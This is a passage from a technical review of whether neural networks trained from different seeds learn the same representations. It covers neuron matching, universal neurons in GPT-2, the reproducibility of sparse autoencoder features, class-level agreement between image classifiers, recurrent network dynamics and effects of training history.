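| 3 | 63 |
| 4 | 92 |
| 5 | 75 |

Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so the researchers repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's value reduces uncertainty about another's. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

Sparse prediction explained some of the unmatched units. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 of the 96 units in one network predicted each unit of the other with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 when the prediction could use all 96. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 of the 256 units gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 when the prediction could use all 256. Grouping units that predict one another revealed small sets in the first layer, such as one with four units from each network.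 Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share small subspaces but often use different units to span them.

The evidence for this is good only in the first layer. With the heaviest penalty, the error was close to 0.5 in every layer, roughly what predicting each unit's average would give. Using all the units therefore removed about two-thirds of the error in the first layer, but only a quarter in the second and less in later layers. Poor fitting may partly explain this, since a light penalty gave a lower error than no penalty in all five layers. Li and colleagues said they did not fully understand the failure in the later layers.

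A study with a stricter test found much less in common. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) looked for matching groups of units of any size. Two groups, one from each network, match if weighted sums of each group's units can reproduce every unit in the other group, with an error of at most a fraction ε of that unit's length. To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and repeatedly removes any unit that the other layer's remaining units can't reproduce, until every unit left can be reproduced. The score is the proportion of units that remain.

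Wang and colleagues trained five networks in each setting, using the VGG and ResNet designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the scores were almost zero. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the simple filters in the first layers and, near the output, to the need for accurate networks to agree on their answers. Even in those layers, they found very few matches between small groups of units, let alone between single units.

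The threshold may explain much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the near-perfect partners found in the earlier study. Ignoring the averages, two units with a correlation of ρ form a match on their own only if √(1 − ρ²) is at most ε. For a correlation of 0.9, ε must be at least 0.44.

The score can also drop suddenly as ε decreases. Suppose two layers of ten units share nine directions, and each layer has one direction that the other lacks. If every unit has 10 percent of its squared length in its layer's unshared direction, the other layer can reproduce each unit with an error of √0.1, or 0.32 of its length. The algorithm keeps every unit when ε is 0.32 or more, giving a score of 1, but removes every unit when ε is 0.3, giving a score of 0. CCA would give 0.9 in either case.

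Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks learn different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity. Later work suggests that both are partly true. CKA, which gives most weight to the strongest directions, reliably matched layers across seeds, whereas subspace matching counts a weak unit as much as a strong one. Two networks could agree on their strongest directions and differ in most of the others.

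### Universal neurons in GPT-2

The main study of single neurons in language models is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024). They studied neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, using five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, two sizes of an early language model. Over 100 million tokens of text, they correlated each neuron in one network with every neuron in every layer of the other four of the same size.

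With that much text, the accidental correlations described above are negligible. But neurons can also correlate because both networks respond to the same text, even if neither treats its individual units as special. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer in the other network by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. The rotated layer has almost the same information, but its units are random mixtures of the original neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is

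average over the other four networks of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a rotated unit)

This tests whether individual units recur across networks, not whether the networks are related. A neuron with an average best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.4 has an excess of 0.4, which is below the 0.5 threshold for calling a neuron universal.

In one GPT-2 medium network, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 percent, passed the threshold for universality. The proportion was 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M. The paper suggests that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The threshold is arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges. These percentages can't be compared directly with those for image classifiers,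 because there the threshold of 0.5 applied to the correlation itself.

A neuron's best correlation was usually similar in all four of the other networks. Among universal neurons, the highest and lowest of these four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. A neuron's best partner also tended to be at a similar depth. Whether a neuron has a counterpart therefore seems to depend little on which two networks a researcher compares.

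Universal neurons also look unusual within their own network. They are inactive most of the time but occasionally respond very strongly, and their weights are large. Other neurons' inputs typically follow something close to a normal distribution. Rare, strong responses are what a neuron dedicated to one thing would produce, and Gurnee and colleagues could sort many universal neurons into families:

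| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter, and more weakly tokens that start with it | Found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's place in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
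| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Spread through the network |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada | Not reported by layer |

Other neurons are easier to describe by their effect. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years, and suppression neurons lower it. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. Five Pythia models of different sizes showed largely the same pattern. This pattern doesn't depend on one-to-one matches, so networks may have neurons with similar functions at similar depths even where individual neurons don't match.

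Near-duplicate neurons were surprisingly common. One network had 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the start of a text. Such duplicates favour the best-partner method, because one-to-one assignment would leave some of them unmatched if another network had fewer.

### When universal neurons appear and what they do

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), examined five seeds of GPT-2 small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25, 50 and 75 percent of training). It used the same rotated baseline but only 5 million tokens, and compared one reference network with each of the others separately.

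| Training steps | Neurons with excess correlation above 0.6 (percent) | Above 0.5 | Above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 4.74 | 9.58 |
| 200,000 | 2.35 | 5.56 | 10.99 |
| 300,000 | 2.41 | 5.71 | 11.33 |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the proportion, a far larger effect than that of the additional training. At the 0.5 threshold, the first checkpoint already had 83 percent as many universal neurons as the last, so most of them must have formed in the first quarter of training. The study has no earlier checkpoints to show when.

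Over 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still above the threshold at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90 percent were. Layers 3 to 5 were less stable.

Nandan and colleagues then tested whether the universal neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all for neurons in the first layer. Removing non-universal neurons had little effect, but this difference is hard to interpret. They describe the control as removing all non-universal neurons, which, taken literally, would mean that about 94 percent of the neurons in these layers contribute almost nothing. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, so removing them could do more damage whether or not other networks share them. A better control would remove an equal number of non-universal neurons from the same layers, matched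 for the size of their weights.

### Learned features and two kinds of seed

Networks can represent the same concepts even when few of their neurons are universal. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. If two networks distribute the same concepts differently among their neurons, few neurons will match.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. An autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations x of one layer of a larger network. Its encoder computes thousands of feature activations fⱼ, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and its decoder reconstructs x as a sum of learned directions dⱼ:

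x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more features than the layer has units. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k most active features for each input. Another common design uses ReLU and an L1 penalty on the sum of the feature activations.

Comparing features learned by autoencoders can involve two random seeds: the network's seed, which affects the activations the autoencoder is trained on, and the autoencoder's seed, which sets only its initial weights. If two autoencoders with different seeds are trained on the same network's activations in the same order, any differences between their features come from the autoencoders' initialization, not from the network.

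The two comparisons also require different measures. Within one network, the directions of both autoencoders lie in the same space, so a researcher can compare them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. The coordinates of two separately trained networks don't correspond, so the angle between their directions is meaningless. A researcher has to run the same inputs through both networks and correlate the features' activations instead.

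### Different features from the same activations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. To compare two autoencoders, they found the best one-to-one matching of features twice, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and its cosine similarity to that partner was at least 0.7 in both.

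Only 42 percent of the features were shared. The choice of matching method made little difference, because most features' assigned partners were also their nearest neighbours. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of one autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the proportion fell slowly with each added seed.

Many unshared features are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature and tested how well the explanation predicted when the feature would be active. Features found by more autoencoders scored higher on average, but many found by only one also had good explanations. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the feature it was matched with in a second autoencoder was only weakly related. A single autoencoder therefore misses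 some interpretable features that one trained from another seed would find. The features that were active least often tended to be the least shared.

The match rate depends heavily on the autoencoder's setup. Longer training raised it, while wider dictionaries and more active features per input lowered it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose found that 30 percent of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, using dictionaries of 131,072 features. They cite earlier work on GPT-2 that found over 90 percent shared, using smaller dictionaries and ReLU.

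More training data also makes learned features more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of strictly matched features rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Even the autoencoders trained on the smaller samples reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token one. A researcher who checks only reconstruction could therefore conclude that an autoencoder has finished learning when almost none of its features are reproducible.

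Ghosh and colleagues also prove when two such autoencoders will learn the same features as the data grows. Both must use the same training objective, their samples must represent the same distribution, training must approach the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the features. If the last condition fails, more data can't help, because two different dictionaries could describe the same activations equally well.

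According to Ghosh and colleagues, work by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that the features that change with the seed carry little of the information needed for reconstruction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. This resembles the result for the first layer of the image classifiers, where small groups of units spanned the same space in different ways.

### Do wider dictionaries make features less stable?

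Wider dictionaries may be adding rarer features rather than increasingly arbitrary ones, even though their match rate falls. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every representation is a sparse sum of directions from one fixed set, which they call atomic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all of these will still recover the most common ones, and that a larger dictionary will keep those and add rarer ones. The conditions include choosing the right number of active features per input and having no two atomic features that always occur together.

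They tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a text into a single list of numbers. For each model, they trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6 percent of the directions for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again at a cosine similarity of 0.7. More common features were more likely to persist.

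Features also recurred when the training texts changed. Dictionaries trained on the same embedding model but different text collections shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. For principal components, the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15 percent and usually close to zero. If the dictionaries had matched only because the collections were very similar, the principal components should have matched too.

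These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. Peng and colleagues measured what happens to the features of a small dictionary, while Paulo and Belrose measured what proportion of a large dictionary is reproducible. Both findings would follow if a wider dictionary keeps the common features and adds many rare ones that depend on the seed. For example, 42 percent of 32,768 is about 13,800 shared features, while 30 percent of 131,072 is about 39,300. Those two figures come from different language models, so they don't isolate the effect of width, but they show how the number of shared features can grow while the proportion shrinks. Paulo and Belrose also used a stricter test, which required the encoder and decoder to agree, while the percentages above from Peng and colleagues compare only the decoder's directions. When Peng and colleagues instead matched features by how their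 activations correlate, fewer persisted in all the larger dictionaries (59.7 percent for Gemini and 66.4 percent for Nemotron).

The persistence of common features supports the atomic theory but doesn't establish it. Any method that learns the most frequent patterns first would probably keep finding them as its dictionary grew, even if the network didn't build its representations from them. The tests also cover only embedding models, and Peng and colleagues list the internal activations of language models as a next step.

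### Features shared between separately trained networks

Peng and colleagues also compared features across their two embedding models, which come from different companies and have representations of different widths (3,072 and 4,096 numbers). They correlated the features' activations because the models don't share a representation space. About 11,000 features matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 at 0.5, between dictionaries of 131,072 features each.

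Some of the shared features are very specific, including features for mechanical bearings, comments in source code, trade tariffs, half-angle identities in trigonometry, and species of milkvetch, a genus of plants. Accidental correlations could not plausibly produce thousands of such matches, so the matches are good evidence that separately developed models can represent the same narrow concepts in ways that the same kind of autoencoder recovers.

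The matches make up only about 8 percent of the dictionary at the stricter threshold, though, and 21 percent at the looser one. The models differ in design and training data as well as seed, so these figures don't measure the effect of the seed alone. Overlapping training data may also explain some of the agreement, since large text models learn from many of the same sources.

Other work compares whole sets of features. Ghosh and colleagues report that Lan and colleagues found similar feature spaces across different language models. Feature spaces can be similar even if few individual features have a match in the other model, as with the units of layers A and B.

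### Different networks or an unstable tool?

Suppose a researcher trains two networks from different seeds, fits one autoencoder to each, and finds that 30 percent of the features match. The researcher can't tell from this result whether the other 70 percent are peculiar to one network, or whether both networks have the same features and each autoencoder found a different selection of them.

The control is to train at least two autoencoders, with different seeds, on each network. All of them should have the same width, sparsity and amount of training data. The researcher then compares autoencoders within a network and between networks, using activation correlations in both cases so that the scores are comparable. Untrained networks of the same design provide a lower reference point. Invented results might look like this:

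| Comparison | Features matched (percent) |
|---|---|
| Same network, different autoencoder seeds | 40 |
| Different network seeds, different autoencoder seeds | 30 |
| Two untrained networks, different autoencoder seeds | 5 |

Changing only the autoencoder's seed loses 60 percent of the matches, and changing the network as well loses only another 10 points, so most of the mismatch comes from the autoencoder. If the second row were 8 percent instead, the networks would differ in most of the features that the autoencoder can reliably find.

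A simple model gives a rough estimate of s, the proportion of one network's features that also exist in the other. If an autoencoder finds each available feature with probability r, a second autoencoder on the same network will find a proportion r of the first one's features, and the match rate between networks will be r × s. Dividing the second row by the first gives s = 30/40, or 0.75. In practice r is higher for common features, so the estimate mostly reflects them, and rarer features may be shared less. Repeating the calculation separately for common and rare features would show whether they are.

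Taking the two rates from different studies would be a mistake. Dividing the 8 percent found between Gemini and Nemotron by the 30 percent found within Llama 3 8B would mix different models, training data and definitions of a match.

Autoencoders should start from different seeds even when they are trained on different networks, because a shared seed can make their dictionaries look alike for reasons unrelated to the networks. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that all the autoencoders in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group align features between neighbouring layers.

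Researchers can also test an unmatched feature by training a linear readout on network 2's activations to predict when the feature is active in network 1, then checking the predictions on new inputs. If the readout succeeds, network 2 contains the information but its autoencoder has failed to isolate it. If it fails while the same kind of readout succeeds on network 1, the feature is more likely to be peculiar to network 1. A successful readout is weaker evidence of a shared feature than a match is, because information can be readable from a network that doesn't represent it as a separate unit.

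Neuron matching avoids the problem of autoencoder instability, because neurons are part of the network and don't change when an autoencoder is retrained. So that can't be why the proportion of universal neurons in GPT-2 is low. But the proportion may still be low because neurons are the wrong unit to compare, a concern that led researchers to use learned features.

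## What networks trained on the same task share, and where they differ

A similarity score of 0.5 between two image classifiers could mean that they arrange the classes alike but the individual images within each class differently, or the reverse. A researcher can find out which by comparing the class averages separately from the images within each class.

### Ten networks and half a million distances

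In a 2020 study of individual differences between networks, Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The copies saw the same images in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Each classified between 84.4 and 85.9 percent of images correctly. Ten copies of a seven-layer network, All-CNN-7, were less accurate, but their accuracies were about as close to one another.

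Every network then received the same 1,000 test images, 100 from each of the ten classes. Mehrer and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer with RSA, using 499,500 distances per network. Their main distance was one minus the correlation between two images' activations. They squared the Pearson correlation r between two networks' distances:

consistency = r²

This is the share of variance that the two lists of distances have in common. Each reported value is an average over the 45 pairs of networks.

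The networks were very similar in layer 1 and grew less alike with depth. Consistency fell to 0.44 in the last layer of All-CNN-C and to 0.71 in All-CNN-7. The last layer of All-CNN-C has only ten channels, as many as there are classes, so being close to the output doesn't guarantee agreement. In ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, consistency was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 0.62, but reached 0.84 in the layer before the output.

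These values are squared correlations, so they look lower than the RSA scores in other studies. A consistency of 0.44 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67, close to the value of about 0.7 that Yang and colleagues found between small language networks trained with different seeds.

Mehrer and colleagues also measured how much the representations change when the training images change. They split the CIFAR-10 images into two halves with the same classes but no shared images, and trained five networks on each half. They then compared pairs of networks that had the same starting weights but were trained on different halves. Consistency between these networks fell with depth about as much as it did between networks with different starting weights. The comparison is rough because these networks had only half the usual number of training images, but it suggests that changing the starting weights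 can alter a representation about as much as replacing all the training images with others from the same classes.

### Class averages agree, individual images do not

To find where the networks' representations differed, Mehrer and colleagues averaged each network's activations over the 100 images of each class. This gave ten points per network, called centroids, and 45 distances between them. They also computed consistency using only pairs of images from the same class.

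| Distances compared, last layer of All-CNN-C | Number | Consistency, correlation distance | Consistency, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of images | 499,500 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Pairs of class averages | 45 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The networks were largely similar in which classes they placed close together. Consistency within classes fell with depth about as much as the full score did, so the networks differed mostly in where they placed each image within its class.

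It may seem odd that the arrangement within classes can affect the full score so much, since only 49,500 of the 499,500 pairs join two images of the same class. The reason is that an image's position within its class also affects its distance to images of other classes. Suppose one image lies at c₁ + u and another at c₂ + v, where c₁ and c₂ are the class averages and u and v are the images' offsets from them. Their squared Euclidean distance is

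‖c₁ − c₂‖² + ‖u − v‖² + 2(c₁ − c₂)·(u − v)

Two networks can agree exactly on the first term and still disagree on the other two.

Averaging also removes noise, which alone could make class averages look more consistent. To check this, Mehrer and colleagues averaged random groups of images instead of real classes. The consistency of these averages mostly fell between 0.14 and 0.81, below the 0.88 for real classes. Averaging therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, although the top of that range is close to 0.88.

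A correlation also depends on how widely the distances vary. Suppose each network's distances are the sum of a shared part and a private part with a variance of 1. If the shared part has a variance of 9, the correlation between networks is 9/10 and the consistency is 0.81. If its variance is 1, they fall to 1/2 and 0.25, although the networks disagree by the same amount. Distances between classes usually vary more than distances within them, so part of the gap between the two scores may come from this. Also reporting the size of the disagreement in the original units would show whether it does.

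Claims about how a single network arranges classes probably carry over to a retrained copy, but claims about how it arranges individual images probably don't. For example, if cats lie closer to dogs than to ships in one copy, they most likely do in the others too. But if a particular cat image lies closest to a particular dog image, it may well have a different nearest neighbor in a copy trained from another seed. Explanations of a network's answer that point to the most similar training images depend on the positions of individual images.

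### What changes the amount of agreement

Consistency depended heavily on the choice of distance, and Euclidean distance gave the highest consistency of those tested. Mehrer and colleagues attribute this partly to its sensitivity to the overall strength of activations. If some images produce strong responses in every network, the lists of distances will correlate even where the finer patterns differ. Scaling every image's activations to the same length before computing distances lowered the consistency.

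Correlation distance has a different weakness, since rotating a layer can change it. Subtracting each unit's average over all the images before computing the distances raised consistency slightly. Agreement fell with depth under every distance tested, though the value of 44 percent depends on which distance is used.

Dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step, made the networks more alike. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of All-CNN-C at each of nine dropout levels. Consistency in the last layer peaked at 0.65 when each unit had a 60 percent chance of being switched off, compared with 0.44 without dropout. Leaving dropout on during recording and averaging the distance tables from ten recordings raised it to 0.68.

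Dropout also pulled the images of each class closer to their average. Since the averages already agreed across networks, this increased overall agreement. At 80 percent dropout the classes were tighter still, but consistency between the class averages dropped from 0.88 to 0.74, and the full score fell too.

In All-CNN-C, networks agreed less in layers that separated the classes better, with a correlation of −0.92. Depth is enough to produce this correlation, because deeper layers both separate classes better and differ more between networks. The correlation is not good evidence that separating classes causes disagreement, because dropout increased both separation and agreement.

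Agreement also changed during training. It was highest after the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell until the representations became fairly stable at around epoch 50 of 350. After that, each network stayed close to its own earlier states and apart from the others. Mehrer and colleagues conclude that training on the task increases individual differences. Networks may also agree more early in training because they respond mostly to simple image properties, such as brightness, on which even random networks agree. Comparing networks early in training could therefore show more agreement than the finished networks have.

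### Dimensions that recur

Researchers can split a representation by class label, or they can split it into dimensions and count how many other networks share each one. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) took the second approach with 20 ResNet-18 image classifiers that differed in their random seed. It used the principal components of nine layers in each network, 36,596 dimensions in all.

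For each dimension d, they used ridge regression to predict its activations from all nine layers of another network, tested the prediction on new images, and recorded the correlation r between predicted and actual values. They repeated this with every other network and took the median:

universality(d) = median of r(d, 1), r(d, 2), …, r(d, m)

The score is near 1 if most of the other networks contain the dimension as some linear combination of their units, and near 0 if only its own network has it.

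Scores ranged from 0 to 1, but most dimensions scored close to 0 and only a small subset scored close to 1. The regression can use any weighted sum of units, so this test is easier to pass than one that looks for matching neurons, and few individual neurons recur in GPT-2. High-scoring dimensions appeared at every depth tested.

Most of a layer's variance can be shared even though most of its dimensions are private. A few principal components account for most of the variance, hundreds account for almost none, and the universal ones tend to be among the largest. Some dimensions may also look private because the regressions used too few images to detect them in the other network. Chen and Bonner fit each regression on about 700 of their 872 images, while each network had more than 1,800 dimensions, so a regression may have missed weak dimensions that the networks do share.

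However, components with large variance are not always universal. Some of the ten largest components in a layer had low universality scores. Someone who interprets the main direction of one network's activations still needs to check networks trained from other seeds to know whether that direction recurs.

A high score also doesn't show that a network learned the dimension. Chen and Bonner repeated the analysis on 20 untrained ResNet-18 networks and again found some dimensions in all of them, because natural images produce certain regularities in any stack of random filters. In the deepest layer tested, these shared dimensions reflected coarse patterns of light and dark. Their RSA correlation with the meanings of the images' captions was only 0.05, compared with 0.37 for the 100 most universal dimensions in the same layer of nine networks trained on different tasks, and 0.00 for the 100 least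 universal ones.

The universal dimensions of the 20 trained classifiers were also the easiest to predict from brain scans of people viewing the same images. The rank correlation between universality and predictability was 0.61, or 0.29 after allowing for the size of the components. Reducing each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions hardly changed its RSA score with the visual cortex, and on average improved it slightly. Because a good match to the brain comes mostly from dimensions that all the networks share, it may reveal little about any one network.

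Whether a dimension is universal depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share a dimension for red pixels, but that dimension would have little in common with the representations in other networks or in the brain.

### What the recurring dimensions contain

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked what the shared dimensions contain. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision models and computed a table S of similarities between the photographs for each model. They then approximated each table as

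S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it. Because every model received the same photographs, the columns of different models are directly comparable. Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of every two models one to one, measured how well each pair matched, and corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs.

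After the correction, the scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Independent runs on the same model agreed at only about 0.84, so the best dimensions reached 64 percent of the highest attainable score. One-to-one pairing may also make the scores too low where one model splits a dimension that another keeps whole.

The content of the dimensions fits the split by class that Mehrer and colleagues made. The photographs came from 1,854 categories with 12 examples each. About 78 percent of the variance lay between categories in the most universal tenth of the dimensions, compared with about 29 percent in the least universal tenth. When human raters saw the 64 photographs with the highest values on a dimension, they could make no sense of 78 percent of the dimensions with low universality, but this fell to 4 percent for those with high universality.

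An interpreter who keeps only the dimensions that make sense to people will therefore tend to keep the ones that other networks share. That would leave out a good part of how the network arranges its inputs. When Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced S, the loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01). This near-zero correlation is compatible with the finding that universal principal components are usually large, because the two methods divide the representation differently. Fifty dimensions fitted together to reproduce one table are bound to be more equal in size than thousands of principal components.

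Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet classification task, architecture had no statistically significant effect. But some of their comparisons, such as one with nine models in three groups, were so small that they could detect only very large effects. The training task clearly mattered in at least one set of models. Among 23 networks of identical design trained on the same images, training on tasks such as recognizing objects and scenes produced more universal dimensions than training on tasks such as removing noise.

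### Different geometry, similar dynamics

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, combining its previous state h with the new input x to compute its next state, h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t). Researchers can compare different networks' states, as they would the activations of any layer, or they can compare the networks' update rules F.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) combined four architectures, two nonlinearities, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations with 30 seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks on each of three tasks.

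In the memory task, a network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and must continuously output the last pulse on each, so it has 2³ = 8 combinations to remember. To see how networks do this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for their fixed points, states that stay the same when no new input arrives. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one per combination, arranged like the corners of a cube. It also had unstable fixed points between the corners, from which even a small push sends the network towards one corner or another.

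One study represented each network as a graph whose nodes were the network's fixed points. The links gave the probability of ending at one fixed point after starting near another, based on 100 trials from each starting point. The graphs were very similar across architectures and nonlinearities, but when SVCCA was used to compare the networks' states, the networks clustered by architecture and nonlinearity.

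Two networks can arrange their memories differently and still have the same graph, because the graph records only the transitions between memories. If one network places its eight memories at the corners of a cube and another at the corners of a long, bent box, the distances between memories differ, but from any given memory, the same pulse still moves both networks to the same next memory.

The other two tasks gave similar results, with some exceptions. Networks trained to produce a sine wave of a given frequency all did so by circling a fixed point at nearly the right speed. In the third task, a network had to add up one noisy signal while ignoring another. All the architectures kept the running total along a line of fixed points, but the simplest architecture used a single direction while the more complex ones spread the total over many. The arrangement of the fixed points still differed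 somewhat between nonlinearities.

In the same study, SVCCA scores on the adding task depended more on a network's nonlinearity than on whether it could do the task, which is a reason to interpret them cautiously. Trained and untrained networks with the ReLU nonlinearity were on average more similar to each other than trained ReLU networks were to trained tanh networks.

The networks' dynamics agree somewhat less than the graphs suggest. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could compare only graphs with the same number of fixed points, so they left out the networks with an unusual number, which made up less than 10 percent of the total. Those networks are the most likely to have found a different solution.

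Later work found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions on several tasks. The dynamics fell into a handful of classes, and a network's activity on ordinary inputs only partly predicted its class. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms also reached the same behaviour with several internal structures. In most runs, the group of units that produced the slow theta rhythm was relatively independent, but other features were less consistent.

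*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* searched for unusual solutions by training networks one after another and penalizing each for activity that a linear map could predict from the activity of earlier networks. The resulting networks solved the standard tasks without relying on fixed points, instead holding information in patterns of activity that kept changing. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult, unfamiliar conditions. These tasks therefore don't require fixed points, even though ordinary training tends to find them.

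An explanation of one recurrent network is more likely to apply to other networks if it describes the network's fixed points rather than the distances between its states. It still takes several seeds to rule out that the network's solution is only one of a few classes that training can produce.

Feedforward language models offer less evidence of this kind. In the PolyPythias runs, the same information becomes readable at about the same time, but this finding concerns content rather than mechanism. *Embryology of a Language Model* maps short passages of text by how each of a small model's 16 attention heads responds to them. It reports that the same kinds of token appear in the same regions of the map across four seeds, but the comparison was by eye, with no similarity score or chance level.

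### Does training history leave a trace?

The networks in these studies differed throughout training. Mutlu asked whether networks that differed only earlier in training would still have different representations at the end. In the digit experiment described in the opening section, the two networks in each pair differed only in the order in which they first learned two groups of digits. Both then went through the same long final phase, with the same batches. If that phase erased the effects of the order, their representations should have become the same.

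The score for each pair was

H = 1 − (CKA in the second convolutional layer + CKA in the hidden layer after it) / 2

so 0 means perfect agreement in both layers. Mutlu declared in advance that a pair counted as matched once both networks had at least 97 percent accuracy and differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs reached this point. Their average H was 0.139, with a 95 percent interval from 0.127 to 0.153. No matched pair scored below 0.103.

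The result didn't depend on choosing the moment of comparison by accuracy, which could have favoured some stage of training. After 10,000 training steps in the final phase, H averaged 0.153 over all 20 pairs. Mutlu trained five new pairs for longer, and H was 0.190 after 50,000 steps. The increase is uncertain with so few pairs, but the difference showed no sign of fading.

Learning different digits in each phase is an extreme kind of training history, because the network uses only half of its outputs in each phase. In another experiment, both phases contained all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. Five pairs had an average H of 0.162 when their accuracies matched, so the effect doesn't require the phases to have different labels.

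Mutlu also tested one possible cause. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for an input receives no correction from that input, so a unit that stops activating early in training may never recover. LeakyReLU lets a small signal through instead. Switching to it lowered the average H after 50,000 steps from 0.155 to 0.115, and H fell in all five pairs. The difference was not significant in the usual tests, but the rank test's p-value of 0.0625 is the smallest that test can give with five pairs.

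Layer width does not explain the high CKA that remains. The probe set had 2,000 images, and the two layers gave only 64 and 128 numbers per image, so chance alone would give a CKA of at most about 0.06.

The experiment's main gap is that it has no baseline pairs of networks that differ only in seed, or only in how the final batches were shuffled. Training can amplify tiny differences, so two networks with the same history might also have drifted apart by 0.14 after a few changes to the order of the batches. In that case, H would measure how easily training diverges and would provide little evidence about the order of the tasks.

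It is still unknown whether a network's training history can be read from its representation, but the networks that Mutlu trained could help to answer this. If the order of the tasks affects the representation in a characteristic way, networks that learned 0 to 4 first should resemble one another, across seeds, more than they resemble networks that learned 5 to 9 first. Applying the label-shuffling test for two training conditions to whole networks would show whether they do. So far, the finding is only that two small networks can keep different representations through long identical training.

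The experiment was also limited to one small network design and one easy dataset. It averaged each convolutional channel over the image, which discards information about where in the image the channel responded.

Some networks go through several training phases, such as a language model that a company trains on general text and then on conversations. The final phase alone may not explain what is inside such a network, even if it explains the network's behaviour.

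### Why equal behaviour leaves the representation open

Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity, are simple enough to analyse exactly. Braun and colleagues (2025) use them to show that a task leaves some directions of the hidden representation free. With one hidden layer, the network computes

y = W₂W₁x

and its hidden representation is h = W₁x. Training on outputs constrains only the product W₂W₁, which leaves two kinds of freedom.

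- **Mixing the hidden units:** as explained earlier, the next layer can undo any invertible mixing M. The hidden representation can therefore change from h to Mh, which can stretch distances by any amount, while the output stays the same.
- **Adding directions that the output ignores:** if W₂ gives no weight to some direction of the hidden layer, W₁ can put anything there.

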